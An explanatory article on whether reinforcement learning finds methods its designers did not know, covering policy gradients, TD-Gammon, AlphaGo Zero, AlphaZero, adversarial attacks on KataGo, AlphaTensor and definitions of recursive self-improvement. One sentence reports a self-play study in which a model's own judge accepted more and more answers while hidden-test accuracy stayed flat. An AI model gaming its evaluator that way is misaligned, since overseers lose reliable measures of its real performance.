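# Can reinforcement learning find techniques its designers did not know, and can AI systems improve themselves that way?

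## How reinforcement learning finds things, and what counts as a discovery

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It tries something, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The people who build the system decide what counts as a good result but don't specify how to achieve it, so the system can learn a method that none of them had thought of.

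Training an AI system is a task with a measurable result. If this kind of optimisation finds methods that nobody supplied, then a system working on its own training or code might find ways to improve itself that nobody knows. But "discovery" can also mean finding a method that is new to the system, although people have known it for centuries, or a useful trick that doesn't help the system find the next one.

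### The loop

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a widely used textbook, defines RL as learning what to do to maximize a numerical reward, with no teacher to point out the right action. The policy is the rule by which the system chooses its next action. In current systems it is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action. The system makes an attempt by drawing one action from those probabilities, or a long string of them (a whole game, a proof, a computer program). A simulator, a checking program or a person then scores the attempt, and the score is the reward. An update adjusts the policy to make high-reward attempts more probable, and the loop repeats, often for millions of rounds.

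In imitation learning, by contrast, an expert demonstrates the task and the system learns from the gap between its own behaviour and the demonstration (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Once the gap closes, the system has nothing left to learn from. Before RL, a language model learns by imitation on a vast scale, since it is trained only to predict text, most of which people wrote.

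Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitation alone will probably not make AI exceed human ability in many important fields, because human data does not contain theorems and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. They also argue that if a person grades actions before anyone has seen their consequences, the system cannot find strategies that the grader undervalues. They therefore want rewards that come from the world, such as exam results or the measured strength of a material. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Their evidence comes mostly from games and formal mathematics, where exact rules settle every result, and they concede that the earlier game-playing agents never moved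 from such closed problems to open-ended ones.

### The update, with an example

Policy gradient methods are a family of RL methods that shift a policy's probabilities towards attempts that scored above average. The simplest case is a single choice among a fixed set of options. Each option *a* has a preference score θ(*a*), and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: π(*a*) is exp θ(*a*) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the options. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the expected update as

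θ(*a*) ← θ(*a*) + η · π(*a*) · (r(*a*) − r̄)

where η is the step size, r(*a*) is the option's reward and r̄ is the average reward that the policy earns at present. In words, an option's score rises if the option pays better than average and falls if it pays worse, and the size of the push depends on how often the policy already picks it.

That last factor causes the problem. For example, if options A, B and C have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and C earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.01.

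| Option | Probability | Reward | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.0090 |
| B | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.0009 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0099 |

If C had started at a probability of 50%, its push would have been 0.25, about 25 times as large. With a step size of 0.4, the value that Mei and colleagues use, the first update raises C from 1% to about 1.007%. C reaches 50% after roughly 150 updates, and nearly half of them are needed to get from 1% to 2%.

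A real system does not know these averages and has to sample. In the version that Sutton and Barto give, the system tries one option and compares its reward with a baseline, the average of past rewards. If the reward is above the baseline, the chosen option's score rises and all the others fall; if it is below, the reverse happens. A single success with C raises its probability from 1% to about 2%. But success comes once in a hundred attempts on average, and 37% of runs of a hundred attempts have none. Until the first success, every reward is zero and so is the baseline, so the scores do not change. The score of an option with a probability of zero never changes, because the factor π(*a*) makes its update zero whatever reward it would have earned.

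A fairly good alternative can further delay learning the best option. Mei and colleagues ran the exact update on three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy started with 5% on the best option and 1% on the runner-up, it came close to the optimum within 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, it needed more than 7,000. The first update shows why. The policy's average reward is 0.149, so the push toward the best option is 0.01 × (1.0 − 0.149), or 0.0085, while the push toward the runner-up is 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.149), or 0.0376, more than four times as much. In tasks with many successive decisions, the delay can grow exponentially, as *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves, and the probability of the best action can fall for a long time before it recovers.

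RL systems nevertheless end up behaving very differently from how they began. One reason is exploration, which means trying actions that the policy does not yet favour. Sutton and Barto describe a rule that adds a bonus of c·√(ln *t* / N) to each option's estimated value, where *t* counts all attempts, N counts the attempts with that option and c sets the strength of the effect. The rule tries any new option first. It does well on a test problem with ten options, but Sutton and Barto judge it usually impractical for the enormous numbers of situations that games or programs involve.

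Partial credit probably matters more. Suppose a good solution needs five unusual steps in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. The system will find all five about once in 100,000 attempts. But if the reward gives credit for the first step alone, or if the system has learned to estimate which half-finished positions are promising, it finds that first step about once in ten attempts, learns to take it often, and can go on to the second. Neural networks also help because they use the same internal numbers across situations, so a success in one can make similar actions more likely in another. Where the system can't build up a solution in steps, it has to find the whole thing by chance, and the rarity of such successes limits what language models trained on checkable answers can learn.

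### What people supply

Designers make several choices before the first attempt. They choose the reward, which defines success. They fix the space of possible actions, so a chess program can find any sequence of legal moves but nothing else. They write the learning rule and build a simulator, which computes the consequences of actions, or a verifier, which checks results and so supplies the reward. They often supply prior data too, such as the human proofs given to AlphaProof or the text used to train a language model.

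The AI company DeepMind described its Go program AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018) disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that what any system can do depends on its built-in algorithms, knowledge and ways of representing the problem, as well as its experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing built in. Programmers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, the layout of the board, a procedure for searching through moves and countermoves, and special handling of the board's symmetries. Marcus thought DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games came closer to a blank slate, because it worked from screen pixels, the score and the joystick moves, without being given rules or a search procedure.

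The paper on AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, supports Marcus's point that the slate was not blank. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the designers provided perfect knowledge of the rules, a network shaped to fit the board, a cap on game length and a level of random exploration scaled to the typical number of legal moves. They provided no strategy, such as an opening book, values for the pieces or advice about king safety. The knowledge they built in concerned how to search for good chess, and hardly at all what good chess looks like. The lack of built-in strategy matters more for the question of discovery, but the need for built-in rules explains why the same success does not come automatically in fields where nobody can write down the rules.

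### Questions to ask of a claimed discovery

The strength of the evidence for a discovery depends on who already knew the method. During training, AlphaZero found and frequently played all twelve of the most common human chess openings. Its designers had not supplied them, but human players had worked them out long before. A method that surprises the designers is stronger evidence, and one that no specialist knew is stronger still. Showing that no specialist knew it is hard, because somebody has to search the literature, and if the system was trained on a large part of what people have written, the idea may have been in its training data.

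Whether the result is a new idea or a new combination of known ones is less clear. At a low enough level everything is recombination, because a proof is a string of known inference steps and a sorting program is a string of known machine instructions. The distinction is therefore only meaningful at the level at which practitioners describe their own methods. The result is a combination, possibly a very valuable one, if an expert can summarize it as technique X applied before technique Y. It is arguably a new idea if the expert needs a new concept to explain why it works. Many results will fall in between, and reasonable people will classify them differently.

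A more tractable test is whether a simpler search would have found the same thing. In the example above, random sampling from the starting policy would find C after a hundred attempts on average, and RL takes just as long to reach its first success. If one success is enough, as with a proof or a fast algorithm, RL has added nothing up to that point. Its advantage comes later, when updates make it likely enough to find solutions that the starting policy would practically never have produced. A budget-matched comparison checks for this advantage by giving a simpler method the same computation or number of attempts. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) suggests drawing many samples and keeping the best, or running a larger search with the original system. Without such a comparison, a striking result may only show the effect of using a lot of computation.

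Finally, discoveries differ in whether they can improve the system that found them. A better chess opening does not improve a chess program's learning rule, but a faster way to multiply matrices might speed up the training of the kind of system that found it, since much of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication.

### Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Self-improvement here means that a system's output makes that system or its successor better at its tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that "better" always means better according to some evaluator, and the evaluator can be wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test did not change.

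Recursive self-improvement demands more: the change must also make the system better at producing the next improvement. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

X₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Iₖ(Xₖ ; Φₖ)

X is what is being revised at round *k*, such as a model's weights or an agent's code, and Φ is the feedback. I is the improver, the part of the system that proposes and selects changes. If the improver stays the same from round to round, the process is ordinary self-improvement, however long X keeps getting better. Self-improvement is recursive only if the improver also changes and the new one is better at improving X than the old one.

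Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, shows that the line between plain and recursive self-improvement is not always sharp. A stronger player generates stronger opposition and more instructive games, so each gain affects how the next one comes about, which is the criterion *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses for recursion. Self-play does not qualify under the narrower definition, which treats the learning rule as the improver, because that rule never changes.

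The idea of self-improving AI is much older than the systems that attempt it. The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It must first prove that a rewrite is beneficial, so it has to skip any improvement it cannot prove.

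A rising score for the final system doesn't establish that the improver has got better, so experimenters have to measure the improver itself. In the audit by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver ran a swap test, which compares an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on the same budget. For Good's intelligence explosion, later improvers would have to keep winning this comparison round after round, by a growing margin, after counting all the resources each round used.

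## Go, chess and backgammon learned by self-play

Board games provided the first clear cases of a program finding moves that experts did not know and later adopted. A computer can play a board game against itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won. The main line of work runs from a backgammon program of the early 1990s to AlphaZero in 2017.

### TD-Gammon

Backgammon is a race in which dice determine how far the pieces may move. Each turn has 21 possible dice combinations, with about 20 legal plays for each, which is too many for the deep look-ahead that worked in chess. Programmers therefore tried to write down how experts judge a position, or to train networks on expert games. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that instead learned to judge positions by playing against itself.

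TD-Gammon's neural network estimates the likely result from any position, and the program picks the play that leads to the best estimate. The network starts with random weights and learns from the difference between one estimate and the next:

change in weights = α · (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the estimate at move *t*, α is the step size, and ∇Yₖ is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate at move *k*. The sum runs over all moves up to *t*, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how strongly each correction affects the estimates for earlier moves. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% after a move, the network had probably undervalued the earlier position, so the update raises its estimate there. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, the results shape the network's estimates of positions as early as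 the opening.

The first networks received only the number of checkers at each point on the board. Their early games were close to random and often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games the best of them matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using hand-designed features. Tesauro then gave the new network those features too, so the strongest version relied on some human knowledge of backgammon. It overtook every earlier program, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

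TD-Gammon changed how experts play some backgammon openings. For 30 years, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always "slotted", which means leaving a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong position next turn. TD-Gammon compared the possible moves with a "rollout", playing each resulting position to the end thousands of times with different dice, and the results favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers. Robertie published the analysis in 1992, a few top players won tournaments with the split, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments. Those wins are important separate evidence for the split, because a flaw in TD-Gammon's play could have biased the rollouts.

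RL may not be the only reason programs learned backgammon so well, though. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair trained a network by hill-climbing. They started with all weights at zero, tried changes, and kept those that did well against the current champion. This produced a competitive player without RL. Self-play and the game itself probably explain much of the success, and Tesauro also thought the dice helped by forcing the program into varied positions. But the hill-climbing player was some way short of world-class, and the result doesn't show whether hill-climbing would have found the split.

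### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by enclosing them. The policy network of DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and policy-gradient RL then refined it. A second network learned from self-play games to predict the winner, and a search procedure used both networks to look ahead.

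In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A network trained on human games can produce such an estimate, because it outputs the probability that an expert would choose each move. AlphaGo still played the move because its other training and its search favoured it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying afterwards, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

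Lee's own 78th move in the fourth game had the same estimated probability, 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win. Such a low probability shows that a move is unusual, but people sometimes find such moves too. AlphaGo's move was also only one move in one game, and AlphaGo had studied human play. A program that developed unusual strategies without starting from human games, and won consistently with them, would be stronger evidence.

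### How search taught AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017. For each position, its single network outputs a probability *p* for every move and a value *v*, which predicts who will win. It started with random weights and played only itself.

Before each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move *a* with the highest value of

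Q(*a*) + c · P(*a*) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(*a*))

Q(*a*) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. P(*a*) is the network's probability for it, N(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves, and c sets the amount of exploration. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. Moves that lead to good positions get more simulations. The program then chooses its actual move according to the visit counts N(*a*).

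The share of visits that a move receives, written here as *s*(*a*), is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because the search has looked at what happens next. Training therefore adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *s*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the predicted value towards the actual result *z*, and the second pulls the network's probabilities towards the search's. In the next round the search starts from better guesses, looks further along good lines, and gives the network something better to copy.

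This largely avoids the slow start of the plain policy gradient, where a winning option with a probability of 1% received a push of only 0.0099. Here the push on a move's score is *s*(*a*) − *p*(*a*), so if the network gives a move 1% and the search gives it half the visits, the push is 0.49, about 50 times as large.

The search still has to try the move, so the designers mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.01% and the noise gives it 20%, the search starts with about 5% for that move. It can then drop the move if the resulting positions look bad.

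The new knowledge comes from the rules, through a great deal of calculation. Simulating moves reveals consequences that the network missed, and training adds these results to the network so that later searches don't have to work them out again. In a tournament among versions of the program, search raised the final network's Elo rating to 5,185, from 3,055 when it played its most probable move with no look-ahead. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games.

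After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

During training, AlphaGo Zero also found corner sequences, called *joseki*, that professionals have long used. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is common among professionals. It later switched to a variation that, according to Silver and colleagues, was previously unknown. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern, surprisingly late, although human beginners learn them early.

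Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54% of professionals' moves on a test set, against 49% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. Because the two networks had the same design, the difference must come from the training. The self-taught player was stronger but played less like professionals, which is good evidence that it had learned something other than human style through self-play.

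### AlphaZero and what people still supplied

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. It dropped the tricks that relied on Go's symmetry and used almost the same settings for all three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. Its results in matches of 100 games each were as follows.

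| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so what AlphaZero had learned made up for a much smaller search. However, the match did not compare the programs on equal computing budgets, because they ran on different kinds of hardware and AlphaZero's training had used a very large amount of computation.

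The learning procedure generalised across games, but each game needed its own training run from scratch, and somebody had to program its rules. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

Those rules gave the program a perfect simulator and an unambiguous reward. AlphaGo Zero ran roughly 1.6 trillion simulations in its first three days, assuming 200 moves a game. Even in Go, the reward took some care to specify, because the scoring rules that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. The designers used a different rule in training that can score any final position.

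The designers wrote the search procedure, and it stayed fixed while the network learned. Before the 40-day run, they retuned its settings with an automatic optimiser, using the network from the three-day run. This was a small step towards a system that improves its own way of learning, but people decided when to retune and which settings the optimiser could change.

### What human players learned

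Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined whether superhuman AI had affected professional Go. They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and used a superhuman Go program to estimate the quality of each. They compared the estimated chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's move, which required generating 58 billion alternative game patterns, about 10,000 for every human move.

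Professional players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues conclude that the programs may have prompted players to leave traditional strategies and explore new moves.

The timing fits that explanation, but the study observed players and did not assign some of them to train with AI. It also used a Go program to score their play, so professionals who copied a program's habits would score higher even where the habit was only a matter of style. Still, the programs were far stronger than any human player, so their evaluations are probably right much more often than not. The backgammon evidence avoids part of the problem because players tested the new opening in tournaments against other people.

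People can copy a good move without understanding it, so Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and choosing positions that illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all four got better at solving them. The paper's analysis suggests that some of the concepts may go beyond existing human knowledge of chess.

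The grandmaster study is stronger evidence than a list of surprising moves that AlphaZero found new ideas, not just new combinations of known ones. But it tested only four players, and practice on a type of position can raise scores by itself. The study is better evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero than that nobody had thought of these ideas before.

### Where self-play leaves gaps

A program can beat every professional and still have elementary weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program that also learned by self-play. The best-known attack lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It could beat KataGo even when KataGo's search made 10 million visits per move, over 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training. One of the researchers,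 a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack by hand and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports the results of adapting the attacking program to the new versions.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
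| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Between these two versions, the developers had trained KataGo on positions from the attack that won 65% of its games, but a further adapted attack still won more than half. The defence helped, since the original attack had won more often against an undefended KataGo. But the later attacks used shapes that people handle easily, and the extra training had not taught KataGo a general rule for dealing with them.

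Tesauro warned in 1995 that, in a game without dice, a self-taught program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a bad strategy that works well against itself. KataGo's overall strategy is excellent, but something similar probably happened with ring-shaped groups. Self-play corrects a network only on the positions it reaches. If both players misjudge these groups in the same way, neither will exploit the mistake, so it never shows up in the results. More search helps only a little because it relies on the same network to decide which lines of play to follow and how to judge them.

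The attacks were also discovered by RL. Training against KataGo found a winning technique that KataGo's own self-play had missed, which suggests that a learner needs varied opponents as well as strong ones. The attacks also show why a program's record against its own earlier versions is an unreliable measure of improvement. Silver and colleagues anchored AlphaGo's ratings to matches against people because ratings from self-play alone came out unrealistically high.

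### The "era of experience"

In a chapter written for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, Silver and Sutton argue from the success of these programs that the field gained breadth when it turned from game-playing systems to language models, but lost the ability to discover new knowledge. They expect the next generation of systems to have both. Sutton also set out the argument in a talk that Amii, a Canadian AI institute, published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

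Silver and Sutton propose a substitute for each thing that the rules of Go provided. Instead of being given a simulator, a system would learn a "world model", a network that predicts the consequences of its actions, and would correct it from experience. The reward would come from another network, which would combine measurable signals to suit the user's goal. For a goal such as getting fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the combination would be adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction. The system would also learn continuously over months or years, so it could pursue results that take a long time to appear. Silver and Sutton think that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for this.

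*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a perfect simulator is hard to build for most real problems, and that even where it is possible, an engineer may need months or years. A system trained in a learned simulator also learns the simulator's errors. Unlearning them can take millions of real interactions and is sometimes impossible. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cautions that a robot's success in simulation does not by itself show that its skill will transfer to the physical world.

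The rules of a board game provide much of what an agent needs to learn by simulation. *PAN 2* (2026), a paper on world models, lists three requirements for a simulated world in which an agent can learn: the simulation must carry the world's state from one action to the next, hold information the agent has not yet discovered, and extend the world consistently as the agent explores. In Go, meeting the first requirement takes a few lines of code, and the other two don't arise because both players see the whole board.

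Rewards are also harder to find outside games. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives the example of websites, which often don't show whether an agent's action achieved what the user wanted. *Echo* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents working in open-ended settings, where no automatic check can determine whether a change served the task's real purpose.

When an environment provides no reward, another model can supply one by judging the agent's attempts. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for 3D virtual worlds that improves this way. Google's Gemini model proposes tasks and scores the attempts, and the agent trains on its own scored experience. But Gemini can misjudge an attempt, whereas the rules of Go determine who won. The agent also still practises in a virtual world that somebody else built.

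Silver and Sutton are right that the world is full of measurable results, so the critics are least convincing when they suggest that rewards don't exist. The more serious difficulty is that many of these results are slow and expensive to obtain. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million finished games in three days, while a system that teaches Spanish and takes exam results as its reward may wait months for each one. A world model's predictions could replace these results only if they stayed accurate for the unfamiliar strategies the system is meant to discover, and the model has the least data about those strategies.

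Some problems outside board games also have exact rules and results that a computer can check in a fraction of a second. Matrix multiplication is one, and DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to it in a system called AlphaTensor.

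## Faster matrix multiplication and sorting

Multiplying matrices and sorting lists are among the most common operations in computing, and people have spent decades making both faster. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaDev (2023) searched for faster algorithms by treating algorithm design as a one-player game. New results are easier to identify here than in Go, because a computer can check exactly whether such an algorithm is correct and published records show what people had already achieved.

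### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, the schoolbook method pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. For 2×2 matrices, the top-left entry of the product C is

c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁

and the other three entries have the same form. Each needs two multiplications, which makes eight in all. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven.

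| Products | Entries of the result |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ |
| m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ |
| m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ |
| m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | |
| m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

In c₁₂, for example, m₃ contributes −a₁₁b₂₂ and m₅ contributes +a₁₁b₂₂. These cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is correct.

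Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it doesn't help with a single pair of 2×2 matrices of numbers. But the entries can themselves be matrices, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, using it ten times takes about 26% as many multiplications as the schoolbook method.

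The smallest number of multiplications needed is unknown even for 3×3 matrices. The best known is 23, from a scheme that Julian Laderman published in 1976. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) presents many different schemes that also use 23.

### AlphaTensor's game

Mathematicians had long known how to restate the problem using a three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor. For 2×2 matrices, the tensor has 4×4×4 cells, with one dimension each for the entries of A, B and C. The cell for a₁₂, b₂₁ and c₁₁ contains a 1 because a₁₂b₂₁ is a term in the sum for c₁₁. Eight of the 64 cells contain a 1 and the rest contain 0.

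Each multiplication in a scheme also has an array. Strassen's m₅ multiplies (a₁₁ + a₁₂) by b₂₂, and the method adds the result to c₁₂ and subtracts it from c₁₁. The array for m₅ has four non-zero cells: +1 for a₁₁b₂₂ and a₁₂b₂₂ in c₁₂, and −1 for the same two products in c₁₁. Only a₁₂b₂₂ in c₁₂ belongs in the answer, so the arrays for the other six multiplications have to cancel the other three cells. A scheme is correct exactly when its arrays add up to the target array.

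*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a game. The player starts with the target array and tries to reduce it to zeros. On each move, the player chooses one multiplication by specifying how much of each entry of A and B goes into it and which entries of C receive the result. The game then subtracts that multiplication's array from what remains of the target. Each move earns a reward of −1, so the scheme with the fewest multiplications scores best. A player who runs out of moves before reaching zeros receives a further penalty, based on an upper limit for the number of moves still needed.

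AlphaTensor played this game with a version of AlphaZero's network and tree search. The game has far more possible moves per turn than Go, which has a few hundred. For 4×4 matrices with coefficients of only 0 and 1, a move is three lists of 16 entries each, so there are 2⁴⁸ possible moves, about 280 trillion. The network therefore generates a sample of moves, and the search considers only those.

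Random play would practically never reach an array of zeros, and a one-player game has no opponent of matching strength to learn from. Fawzi and colleagues supplied other kinds of experience:

- They made 5 million solved puzzles by choosing multiplications at random and adding up their arrays. The network learned to reproduce these solutions while it also learned from its own games. The combination worked much better than either kind of training alone, although the random puzzles did not resemble the real targets.
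- They rewrote each target in about 100,000 equivalent forms. A solution to any one of them converts into a solution to the original.
- They made the search favour moves that might lead to an exceptionally short solution over moves with a good average result, because one excellent scheme is enough.

Training took about a week, with 64 processor cores updating the network and 1,600 programs playing games. AlphaTensor started with no knowledge of existing multiplication algorithms, as Google DeepMind (2022) stresses, but people supplied the game, the training puzzles and a network design suited to this kind of array.

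### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's and Laderman's schemes and beat several records. Its best-known result applies only to arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same operation there, which makes it easier for unwanted terms to cancel. In this arithmetic, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in more than 50 years, and reduced the count for 5×5 matrices from 98 to 96.

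For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor did not get below 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. Its clearest gain was in multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix, where it reduced the record from 80 multiplications to 76. Fawzi and colleagues also combined its algorithms for small matrices to improve the records for more than 70 larger matrix sizes.

Fawzi and colleagues also gave AlphaTensor the problem of multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. They noticed a pattern in its solutions for small sizes, extended it to matrices of any size *n* and proved that it always works. The resulting method needs (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2)/2 multiplications, which is 54 for *n* = 10. When *n* is large, this is about half as many as earlier methods need. People could understand and extend this rule, unlike the 47-multiplication scheme,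 which is a long list of coefficients that explains little.

In another experiment, AlphaTensor was rewarded partly for how fast its schemes multiplied two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on a particular chip, with each matrix divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks. It found schemes that ran faster than two rounds of Strassen's method, despite using more additions, because the compiler could merge their steps more efficiently. According to Google DeepMind, these schemes were 10–20% faster than commonly used algorithms on the same hardware. Schemes tuned for one chip did less well on another.

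This experiment is the most directly relevant to self-improvement. Neural networks use ordinary numbers, so the 47-multiplication scheme, which works only modulo 2, can't speed up their training. A faster scheme for ordinary numbers could speed it up, but it would not make a system like AlphaTensor better at choosing its next move, so the gain would not lead to further gains.

### Simpler searches overtook some of the records

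Later in the same month, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) showed how to reduce AlphaTensor's scheme for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 multiplications to 95. Their paper, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story*, names the algorithm using the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors.

Their method makes small changes, called flips, that keep a scheme correct. Suppose a scheme computes *xy* for one entry of the result and *xz* for another. A flip replaces *xy* with *x*(*y* + *z*) and subtracts *xz* from the first entry to correct for the difference. The scheme still has two multiplications, but one has a new factor. After many random flips, two multiplications may have the same pair of factors, and the scheme then needs only one of them. The program doesn't learn anything from one flip to the next.

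Kauers and Moosbauer also started from the schoolbook method for 4×4 matrices, which uses 64 multiplications, and reached a different scheme with 47. AlphaTensor's most famous record therefore did not require reinforcement learning, although AlphaTensor reached 47 first and showed others that it was possible. Nobody has established which search needs less computation. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) criticises AlphaTensor's complicated design and points out that Fawzi and colleagues did not say how long the trained system took to find its schemes. Sun and Li (2024) independently reproduced AlphaTensor's approach in *OpenTensor* and found efficient schemes with it.

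By 2026 most of the records for multiplying small matrices modulo 2 came from flip searches. The table gives the number of multiplications for three of the problems on which AlphaTensor set a record.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 5×5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 93 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |

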